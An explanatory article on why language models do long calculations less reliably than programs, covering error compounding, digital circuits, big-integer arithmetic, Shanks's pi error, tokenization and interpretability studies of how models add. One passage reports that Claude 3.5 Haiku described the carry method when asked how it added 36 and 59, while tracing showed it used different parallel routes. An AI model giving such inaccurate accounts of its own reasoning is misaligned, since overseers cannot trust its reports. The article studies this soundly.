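# Why language models calculate less reliably than programs, and what that means for measuring AI by task length

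## What is a computation-heavy task?

A computation-heavy task has a fully specified procedure made up of many exact steps that depend on one another. Examples include long multiplication and adding up a year of bank transactions. Before electronic calculators, people did this work by hand, and the word "computer" meant a person who followed fixed rules of calculation and had no authority to depart from them. Teams of computers often did the same sums independently because people make mistakes.

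Programs and large language models now both take on such work. A program is a fixed list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly, however many steps it takes. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict text one small piece at a time. A short program can do exact calculations that would take a person years, but a language model working without tools can explain how to do long multiplication and still get the wrong answer when it multiplies two long numbers. This difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's figures, and it complicates attempts to rate AI by how long its tasks take a person.

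### Two requests

Suppose someone types two requests into the same chat window: multiply 1,234 by 5,678, and write a fair summary of a contract.

The multiplication has one right answer, 7,006,652, and the school method specifies every step needed to reach it. You multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives sixteen partial products. Then you put each product in its column and add the columns, passing carries to the left. A single mistake makes the answer wrong. Losing one carry, for example, can give 7,006,552.

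Two competent lawyers, by contrast, will write different summaries of the same contract, and both can be good. A clumsy sentence does little harm, though omitting something important, such as the termination fee, makes a summary bad. No list of steps leads to a fair summary, because somebody has to judge what the reader needs.

Economists draw a similar distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task "routine" if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Its earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A task is nonroutine if people can do it but can't state the rules they follow. Computation-heavy tasks are a narrower class than routine ones. Fitting a windshield on an assembly line is routine, but it doesn't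 involve a long chain of exact results in which each depends on the one before.

That dependence is what makes length dangerous. If a worker or a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, the chance of finishing *n* steps without a mistake is *p* to the power *n*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

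*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run drops to one half after about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it takes about 693. Real models have varying error rates and sometimes correct their own mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they explain why an error rate too low to notice in a summary can lead to a wrong answer in a long sum.

### How a program runs

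Here is a complete Python program for adding up a list of numbers:

```
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    total = total + n
```

An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, takes the lines in order. It stores a zero under the name `total`. It fetches the first number in the list, adds it to the total and stores the result under the same name. Then it returns to the second line for the next number, and stops when the list runs out. The program is three lines long no matter how many numbers are in the list.

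Those lines don't check whether the total is useful. If the list includes a phone number by mistake, the interpreter adds it to the total.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on units of text called tokens, often word fragments or groups of one to three digits. It receives the digits of a number like 5,678 in the same sequence as the words around them, because it has no separate input for numbers.

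The model produces each token with one forward pass, which is a single run of the network. The network turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers. These lists go through a fixed number of layers, one after another. In a transformer, the design behind today's large models, the layers combine information from earlier positions in the text and transform it. After the last layer, the network gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every request. Even the modest model in *What is an LLM?*, an online course page, has 852,985,920 weights.

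The scores then become probabilities. According to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the probability of a token with score *u* is exp(*u*/*τ*) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The temperature, *τ*, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring token. In the textbook's toy example, with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets 44% at a temperature of 1 and 95% at 0.1. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. It then checks whether to stop, as Hugging Face's *LLM Course* explains. If it doesn't stop, the next forward pass begins.

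Language models make arithmetic errors even without random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose the top-scoring token. This makes its output more repeatable, but it doesn't make the top-scoring digit correct. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested models at zero temperature and found that they still failed more often as calculations got longer.

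The weights come from training. In the main stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nobody programs the rules of multiplication into the network, so it must learn any method of multiplying during training.

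Two additions to this loop matter for calculation. The first is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) gives the example of 23 × 17. A model can write that 23 × 10 is 230, that 23 × 7 is 161, and that the two add up to 391. Each number it writes becomes part of the input for later forward passes, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation.

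The other addition is tool use. The model writes a request in an agreed format, outside software carries it out, and the result goes back into the text that the model continues from. In code execution, the request is a program and an interpreter runs it. For the multiplication above, the model would only have to write `1234 * 5678` and then copy seven digits correctly. As Sinha and colleagues put it, tools shift the burden of execution from probabilistic models to reliable programs, though a model can still fail to call the right tool.

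### Knowing, executing and choosing

A clerk who sends out a wrong invoice may never have learned to multiply, may know how but have made a slip, or may have multiplied correctly using the wrong price for that customer. Discussions of AI and arithmetic often confuse these three explanations, although each needs different evidence.

Zhang's best-known example shows that a model can describe a procedure correctly but fail to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4, a model released by Anthropic in 2025, correctly explained that to compare decimals, you align the points and then compare digit by digit from the left. Its worked example put 9.90 and 9.11 in the right order. But when asked directly whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, it incorrectly answered 9.11.

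An anecdote like this shows that the gap exists but gives little indication of its size. Sinha and colleagues built an experiment to measure execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), any errors had to come from execution. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in that part of the study, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without a chain of thought.

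A second version put many words into a single turn and measured the longest sum a model could get right at least 80% of the time. Large models answering directly managed no more than about six words, while GPT-5, which wrote out its reasoning first, reached 2,176. The models differ in other ways too, but all were given the same dictionary and the same trivial plan, so a failure at seven words did not show that a model failed to understand addition.

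Panda and colleagues also put the whole procedure in the prompt, as 5 to 95 numbered steps, each a single arithmetic operation on earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. These averages are weak evidence about the best systems, since twelve of the fifteen models had 30 billion parameters (weights) or fewer. Many of the failures also came from stopping early or never giving an answer in the required form rather than from arithmetic errors, though a model that stops early has still failed to execute the procedure.

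Stronger models show the same gap on subtler tasks. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a writing task in which exact word counts had to mirror one another. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, and its reasoning showed that it fully understood the pattern, but it was one word off in two of the three pairs. The gap isn't limited to numerical tasks. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of models competing in a simulated market, the small model GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time but acted on it in only one case out of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one set of conditions its actions matched its descriptions. The study describes this gap using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how.

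A model can choose the wrong procedure even when every step is easy. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer by following links through a network of facts, and every network contained a path to the answer. Accuracy still dropped quickly as the paths got longer, mainly because the models committed to a first link that looked good locally but led away from the answer. More careful execution would not have helped, because the plan was wrong.

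A program is an extreme case because it executes almost perfectly and makes no choices beyond those its author wrote into it. Whoever wrote the three-line sum above supplied the knowledge and made the choices beforehand.

### Five tasks on a range

Most jobs fall between multiplication, which is pure computation, and summarizing a contract, which is open-ended. The table orders five tasks by how much of the work someone could write down as rules in advance.

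| Task | Is there a procedure? | How does someone check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A long sum | Yes, complete | Add it again |
| A payroll run | Nearly complete: pay rates and tax tables, plus odd cases that somebody must classify | Recompute, and compare with contracts |
| A proof | None for finding it; strict rules for each step | Go through it line by line, or let software do so if it is in a formal language |
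| Debugging | Good habits, no recipe | Rerun the failing test, which may miss other faults |
| A research plan | None | Wait for the results, often for months |

Payroll is mostly computation, but deciding whether a worker is an employee or a contractor takes judgement, and every later figure depends on that decision. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, calls these two ingredients procedural expertise and expert judgment, and observes that doctors, pilots and electricians all combine them. Mathematical proofs can also involve both, since finding one can take great ingenuity while checking one can be as mechanical as addition.

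That split between finding and checking helps to explain where language models do well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the best predictor is now whether a task is verifiable (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a model can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic score, training can improve it by practice. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the short version, that ordinary software automates what people can specify and neural networks automate what people can verify. Proofs and debugging fit the second description well. A research plan is a judgement task, one with no quick automatic check of success, and fits neither. But Karpathy's rule gives no reason to expect models to stay bad at sums, because sums are among the easiest things to check.

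### Where the two machines meet

Autor's essay describes older and newer computing as opposites, with traditional programs executing procedures faultlessly and AI models handling tacit knowledge well but numbers unreliably. That was fair in early 2024, but it is too strong as a general claim about today's models. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) included 1,234 × 5,678 among seven products, and by a June 2026 update three models were getting all seven right every time. Programs and models now differ mainly in how they handle longer calculations and in how reliable their results are.

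Commercial products combine language models with ordinary programs. Microsoft tested an Excel function, COPILOT, that sent a prompt from a spreadsheet cell to a language model. The company recommended it for summarising comments and sorting them into categories, and told users to use ordinary formulas such as SUM for any calculation that had to be accurate or reproducible. It also warned against using the function for legal documents, where small errors in a summary are not acceptable. The function never left testing, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) reported that Microsoft would switch it off on September 14. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, the remaining assistant uses Claude or GPT models to plan, run and verify multi-step work in the workbook, and can run code through its tools. A user who gets a correct total from such a product may not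 know whether a language model predicted the digits or a formula computed them.

The same mixture complicates measurement. The evaluation group METR rates AI systems by their 50% time horizon, the human task length at which a system is predicted to succeed half the time. An hour of human work counts the same on this scale whether the person spent it adding columns or working out which experiment to run.

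## Why do programs get long calculations right?

Programs get long calculations right because their accuracy per step is extremely close to 100%. Errors compound over a long calculation for programs just as they do for clerks and language models. One processor core can do a trillion operations in a few minutes, and the error rate must stay below about 7 in ten trillion for an even chance of finishing them without an error. Ordinary computers do much better than that because their circuits restore every bit to a clean 0 or 1 and their memory returns exactly what a program stored. Programs can also use loops, which apply the same instructions to input of any length, and integers that can grow as long as they need to.

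### Clean bits and exact memory

*The Digital Abstraction*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, begins with a circuit that represents the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1. The signal passes through a chain of blocks that copy or invert it, and each block adds a small error. If one block turns 0.5 volts into 0.503, no later block can correct the mistake, because 0.503 is also a valid brightness. The errors add up along the chain, and the picture comes out blurred.

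Digital circuits avoid this by allowing only two values, 0 and 1, and by setting stricter limits on outputs than on inputs. In one of the notes' examples, a device must send a 0 as 0.5 volts or less but accept anything up to 1 volt as a 0. It must send a 1 as at least 3.5 volts but accept anything from 3 volts up as a 1. Engineers call this half-volt gap the noise margin. Suppose a 0 leaves one device at 0.4 volts and picks up 0.3 volts of interference on the wire. It arrives at 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0, and the next device produces a new output within the stricter limits, so the interference isn't passed on. A slide from the University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation* reads, "Voltages are restored at every logical step." As long as the noise stays within the margin, engineers can chain together as many of these devices as they like.

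Memory holds bits in the same two-valued form. A program that reads a number back gets the digits it stored, no matter how long ago it stored them or how many other numbers it has stored since. Bits occasionally flip, so servers usually keep extra check bits that let the hardware detect and correct the errors.

### Loops and integers of any size

A loop runs the same instructions on the millionth item in a list as on the first. Software uses loops to calculate with numbers too long for the processor, whose instructions work on a fixed width, typically 64 bits. Python splits a long integer into internal digits of 30 bits, each holding a value up to 1,073,741,823. It adds two such integers by the method taught in school, but in a much larger base. A loop goes through the internal digits from right to left, adds each pair along with any carry, stores the result and passes the new carry on.

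Python's documentation therefore states, in *Built-in Types*, that "integers have unlimited precision", although in practice memory limits their size. Since September 2022, as nkmk explains in *Integer (int) has no max limit in Python 3*, Python has also refused by default to convert integers of more than 4,300 digits to text, because the conversion is slow enough for an attacker to tie up a server with it. The program stops with an error message instead of printing a wrong number.

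### What length costs

A program takes longer to multiply longer numbers. With the school method, multiplying two *n*-digit numbers requires about *n*² partial products, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

Karatsuba's method does better by splitting each number in half. For 1,234 × 5,678, the halves are 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The school method needs four products of halves. Karatsuba's needs three:

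- 12 × 56 = 672
- 34 × 78 = 2,652
- (12 − 34) × (56 − 78) = 484

The middle part of the answer is 672 + 2,652 − 484 = 2,840, which is the sum of the two products the method skipped, 12 × 78 and 34 × 56. Putting each part in its place gives 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. The method then calculates the three smaller products the same way, so doubling the length only triples the work. The work therefore grows as *n* to the power log 3 / log 2, or about *n*^1.585, according to *Karatsuba Multiplication*, a page in the manual of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library. The extra additions make the method slower for short numbers. In *multiplication in cpython*, stummjr notes that Python uses it only when both numbers have more than 70 internal digits (about 630 decimal digits).

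The table compares the two growth rates. The third column assumes a person who does one partial product per second by the school method, without resting or having to add up the products. The last column gives rough computer times, interpolated from measurements made with the number library FLINT in *Fast nonbinary arithmetic* (fredrikj, 2026).

| Digits in each number | School method, *n*² | One person, school method | Karatsuba, *n*^1.585 | Fast library on one core |
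|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | under 2 minutes | about 38 | about 2 billionths of a second |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 12 days | about 57,000 | about a millionth of a second |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years | about 3.2 billion | about 3 thousandths of a second |

The library is this fast partly because the processor multiplies blocks of about 19 digits in one instruction, and partly because for very long numbers it switches to a method based on the Fourier transform, whose running time grows only slightly faster than *n*. Python's built-in integers are slower. At a million digits, CoCalc (2016) found that they took 46.5 times as long as a specialised library, though still a fraction of a second. All of these methods produce the same digits, so choosing a slower one doesn't make the answer less likely to be right.

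### William Shanks and the missing zero

People calculating by hand were also less likely to get longer calculations right. William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in England, calculated pi in his spare time. In 1853 he sent the printer a book that gave pi to 607 decimal places (Samora, 2026, *The Afterlife of Pi*). He extended it to 707 places in 1873, but every digit from the 528th decimal place on was wrong or, at best, right by chance.

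Shanks used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is the sum of an endless series, arctan *x* = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − …, whose terms shrink quickly when *x* is small. Each step is easy, but there were a great many. American Scientist's *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (2014), which reconstructs the work, counts 506 terms for arctan(1/5) alone, each calculated to 709 places. Written out as one sum, the positive terms alone would have filled a sheet of paper two metres wide and a metre high.

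Shanks's first mistake was probably in copying rather than arithmetic. When he extended his calculation from 530 places to 607, one of the terms was a decimal that repeats every 210 digits, so he only had to copy digits he had already worked out. He seems to have skipped a zero, which moved every later digit of that term one place to the left. The error began at the 530th decimal of arctan(1/5). Machin's formula for pi multiplies that number by 16, which moved the error up to the 528th decimal. Shanks made at least three more mistakes in the next 80 digits, all apparently clerical, and in 1873 he added his last hundred places to the faulty result.

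Nobody noticed until the mid-1940s. D. F. Ferguson, who taught at the Royal Naval College, recalculated pi with a different formula, which MacTutor's *William Shanks* gives as

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

Ferguson's value of π disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th decimal, even after Ferguson rechecked his work. *A New Approximation to π* (Smith, Wrench and Ferguson, 1947) describes the checks. After dividing by 16 to get the next power of 1/4, Ferguson multiplied the result by 4,096 and compared it with the power from three divisions earlier. He even checked figures he had copied. Levi Smith and John Wrench, working separately with Machin's formula, found the same errors in Shanks's figures. Their value ran to 808 decimals and agreed with all 710 of Ferguson's. Compared with the digits known today, their published value goes wrong at the 723rd decimal, thirteen places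 after Ferguson's ended.

This Python program does Shanks's calculation by Shanks's formula:

```
def arctan_of_one_over(x, scale):
    power = scale // x
    total, m, sign = 0, 1, 1
    while power > 0:
        total = total + sign * (power // m)
        power = power // (x * x)
        m, sign = m + 2, -sign
    return total

scale = 10 ** 717
a = arctan_of_one_over(5, scale)
b = arctan_of_one_over(239, scale)
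print(4 * (4 * a - b) // 10 ** 10)
```

The program multiplies everything by 10^717 so that it can work in whole numbers. The operator `//` divides and discards the remainder. Each pass through the loop adds or subtracts one term of the series, and the loop stops when the terms reach zero, which takes 513 passes for arctan(1/5). Discarding remainders causes small errors, but these affect only the ten spare digits at the end. The last line drops those digits and prints 3 followed by the 707 decimals Shanks tried to calculate, without the decimal point. Changing 717 to 4010 is enough to get 4,000 decimals.

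Shanks calculated digits of pi on and off for more than twenty years. A laptop can calculate hundreds of digits in microseconds, according to American Scientist. numbertoolkit's *Benchmarks* reports that an ordinary Python library calculated 10,000 digits, about fourteen times as many as Shanks attempted, in 5.2 milliseconds. FLINT's *Applications & benchmarks* reports 100 million digits in 31.6 seconds on one processor core.

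### Where programs go wrong

Some wrong answers come from the way a program stores its numbers. In an example from the Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic*, typing `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. Most programs store numbers with a fractional part in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits, usually 53. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one, so the machine stores an approximation. The newer edition of the tutorial, *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, gives the stored value as 3602879701896397 divided by 2^55, which is very slightly more than 0.1. The hardware then adds the approximations of 0.1 and 0.2 and rounds the result, which is what its designers intended and, according to the documentation, not a bug.

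The error in one operation is usually no more than one part in 2^53, but it can ruin a total. The same documentation gives a list of six numbers, two of them in the hundreds of trillions, that almost cancel out. Their true sum is about 0.0000000000008. A simple loop that keeps a running total returns about −0.005, which has no correct digits. Python includes a more accurate summing function that adds this list correctly, and it also offers exact decimals and fractions, but the programmer has to know to use them.

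Integer calculations can also go wrong in languages that give integers a fixed size. A 32-bit signed integer goes up to 2,147,483,647. In Java, multiplying 50,000 by 50,000 as 32-bit integers gives −1,794,967,296, because the true product doesn't fit and its highest bit is read as a minus sign. Programmers call this overflow, and it can happen without warning. Python's early documentation listed fixed-size "plain" integers alongside unlimited ones in *Numeric Types*. Python 3 has only unlimited integers, though its floating-point numbers still can't exceed about 1.8 × 10^308.

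Programs also have ordinary bugs, and faster methods leave more room for them. The developer who added Karatsuba's method to Python later regretted it, explaining in the forum thread *Faster large integer multiplication* that it takes far more code than the school method and that "every line is another potential source of errors". Some bugs appear only when a calculation is big enough. Numberworld's *News (2025)* (2025) reports that a team preparing to compute 300 trillion digits of pi found a fault in the record-setting program y-cruncher that earlier record holders had missed because their hardware wasn't large enough to trigger it. Hardware also fails on long runs. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, by Yee and Kondo, describes a 94-day calculation that hard-drive errors interrupted five times.

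Like Ferguson, people who compute pi to trillions of digits check the result instead of assuming that every step was carried out correctly. The record reached 314 trillion digits after nearly 110 days on a single server, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* lists a record only if it has been checked, either by a second calculation using an independent method or, for pi, by a separate formula that can compute the last digits directly. The 300-trillion-digit run took 225 days, including downtime, and the check took about six hours. Running the same program again would be a poor test, because a bug in a shared square-root routine, for example, would produce the same wrong digits both times.

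Exact execution does little to protect against a mistake in the instructions. If someone types 293 instead of 239 in the pi program above, it still runs without an error and prints 707 decimals of 3.14467…, each of them correct for the formula as typed. Comparing the result with that of a second program using Ferguson's formula would reveal the mistake, whether a person or a language model had written the first.

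Even an independent check can't catch an error in the problem itself. Suppose a bank's written instructions say to add 5% interest each period but don't say that a period is a year, and the programmer assumes it is a month. A deposit of £1,000 then grows to £1,795.86 in a year, when the bank meant to pay £1,050. The program has calculated the total correctly to the penny, and a second programmer who makes the same assumption will get the same figure. Catching the error takes someone who knows what the account was supposed to pay.

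## What happens inside a language model when it adds or multiplies?

When a language model answers a sum without writing out any steps, it must produce each token of the answer in a single forward pass. A forward pass always has the same number of layers, whereas a program can repeat a loop as many times as the numbers require. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have found that models do short sums by working out several partial facts about the answer in parallel, such as its rough size and its last digit. Most of this research uses models with fewer than ten billion weights, far smaller than today's best.

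### How tokens split a number

Before the first layer runs, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and it doesn't always split numbers in the places long addition requires. Singh and Strouse (2024) compared the schemes then in use in *Tokenization counts*. Some tokenizers gave a number its own token only if it was common enough in the text they were built from, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models used one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

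Starting from the left causes trouble when the answer is longer than the numbers going in. Commas force the tokenizer to group the digits from the right instead:

| | Groups from the left | Groups set by commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

In the right-hand column, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 is 536, 302 + 529 is 831, and 8 + 3 is 11. In the left-hand column, 830 + 352 is 1,182, and a carry from the next group makes it 1,183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 goes at the start of the second token.

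Singh and Strouse gave 90 such sums, with numbers of seven to nine digits, to the March 2023 versions of both models. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as # or a space, worked about as well, as long as they grouped the digits from the right. In a larger test without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8% of the sums right when the answer had more digits than either number. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right but the fourth digit, the first in the second token, wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can fail at a sum because of how the digits are grouped, even when it can do the same sum with the digits grouped differently.

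### Numbers as points on circles

In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the list of numbers that stands for each token has 4,096 entries. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fed GPT-J the integers from 0 to 360 and looked for patterns in these lists. One component grew steadily with the size of the number. Others repeated every 2, 5 or 10 integers. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because we count in tens, and modelled the list for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities:

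*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number at a point on a circle. A component that grows steadily with the number stretches the circle into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. In 36 + 59, for example, the circle with period 10 puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324, because each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Circles with shorter periods make nearby numbers easier to tell apart. The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the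 one with period 2. Researchers call this method the Clock algorithm because adding hours on a clock face works the same way.

Finding a pattern doesn't prove the model uses it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested theirs with activation patching. For example, while GPT-J processes 12 + 59, they replace its internal values for 12 with those it would have had for 36, then measure how much the score for 95 rises. At the most effective layer, the real values raised the score for the new sum by 8.34 on average. Values rebuilt from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21, while values from a fit of the same size using powers of *a* and no circles raised it by only 3.09.

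They also traced which parts of the model do the addition. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which copies information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one position at a time using thousands of simple units called neurons. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 does most of the copying of the two helices to the final position, just before the answer. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. With only 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves kept roughly three quarters of the performance.

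Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is still missing a step, because they couldn't find where GPT-J computes the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, which would turn two angles into their sum. The account also fits less well for the most accurate of the three models they studied. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B got 98% right, GPT-J about 80% and Pythia-6.9B 77%, but the helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two.

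Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested the geometry of the same three models more strictly, on two-digit multiplication as well as addition. They used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity, such as a carry, from a model's internal values. A probe can appear to work while reading a related quantity. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be reading the partial product, 21. They therefore checked whether a quantity was readable, whether its values formed a definite shape, whether the shape belonged to that quantity and not a related one, and whether the answer depended on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four checks, and in 81% the shape came from a related quantity.

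This refines the helix account. The best-supported shapes were helices of changing radius and doughnut-like combinations of two circles. Erasing the directions that a shape occupied lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, so the shapes do affect answers. But a circle for the carry, for example, is weak evidence that the model calculates a carry, because the shape could not be attributed to the answer digit or carry itself in any of the 217 cases that involved one.

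### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, across all four basic operations. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each slightly raise the scores of many possible answers. When the problem is 226 − 68, for example, one of the active neurons in Llama 3 8B is one that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular last digit, or to an even first number. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined effect gives it the highest score.

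The researchers first located the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. When they fixed everything else at its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. The researchers then listed types of rules and matched 91% of these neurons to at least one. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and the problems the rule covered, so the matches are approximate.

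Disabling neurons gives firmer evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got many of the covered sums right because several rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for a given sum brought accuracy close to zero.

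Sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had, on average, slightly more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The problem was therefore how well the rules worked rather than how many there were. All four models put several digits in a token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with one digit per token might work differently.

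The Clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics conflict less than their names suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what neurons do with those representations. For instance, a neuron that responds to even numbers could take its input from the circle with period 2.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, which are units that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

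Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two main routes. In the first, features for approximate size combine into "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together the routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the first route can be off by a few units without changing the answer. No step in this process corresponds to writing down 5 and carrying 1.

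The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains why the network needs this middle step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature detected sums of 5, so that it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two sums give the feature the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 do. If the feature's totals for the first two sums are both high enough, its total for at least one of the other two must be as well, so it will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore has to recognise particular pairs first and combine them afterwards.

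The researchers tested the two routes by reversing the activity of chosen features. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column while keeping the tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit route almost unaffected. This is good evidence for separate routes, but it comes from a close study of one sum, supported by plots of how the features respond to all 10,000 two-digit additions. The imitation network also had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the method doesn't explain why attention copies one piece of information and not another.

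When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the calculation in that conversation too and found the same parallel routes, so the model had not reached its correct answer in the way it described. A model's explanation needn't match its method, because it learns to explain addition from explanations that people have written and learns to add through adjustments to its weights. Claude Sonnet 4's mistake over 9.9 and 9.11 showed that a correct explanation can also accompany a wrong answer.

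### Do heuristics rule out understanding?

A model that adds by heuristics may still understand addition. Carrying out one general procedure is a poor test of understanding, because a three-line program can do that without recognizing that adding a phone number to a bank balance is meaningless. A person who works out that 36 + 59 is a little over 90 and ends in 5 is using heuristics and still understands the sum. The shortcut is also mathematically sound, since an estimate that is off by less than 5, together with the last digit, leaves only one possible answer.

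Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its addition features in texts that don't pose an addition problem. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help with either text, and the model had to detect that each one called for addition.

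Heuristics are less reliable for longer answers. The approximate size and last digit are enough to determine a two-digit answer, but they leave most digits of a ten-digit answer undetermined. Researchers have not found an exact procedure in these models for answering at once that works for numbers of any length, but this does not show that the models have no understanding of arithmetic.

### Carries in longer sums

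Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied addition with longer numbers. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model that reads one digit per token, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. A person adding on paper starts at the right and has each carry ready when it's needed, but the model writes its answer from the left, so it has to allow for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet.

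Wen and colleagues measure the pull of those columns with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

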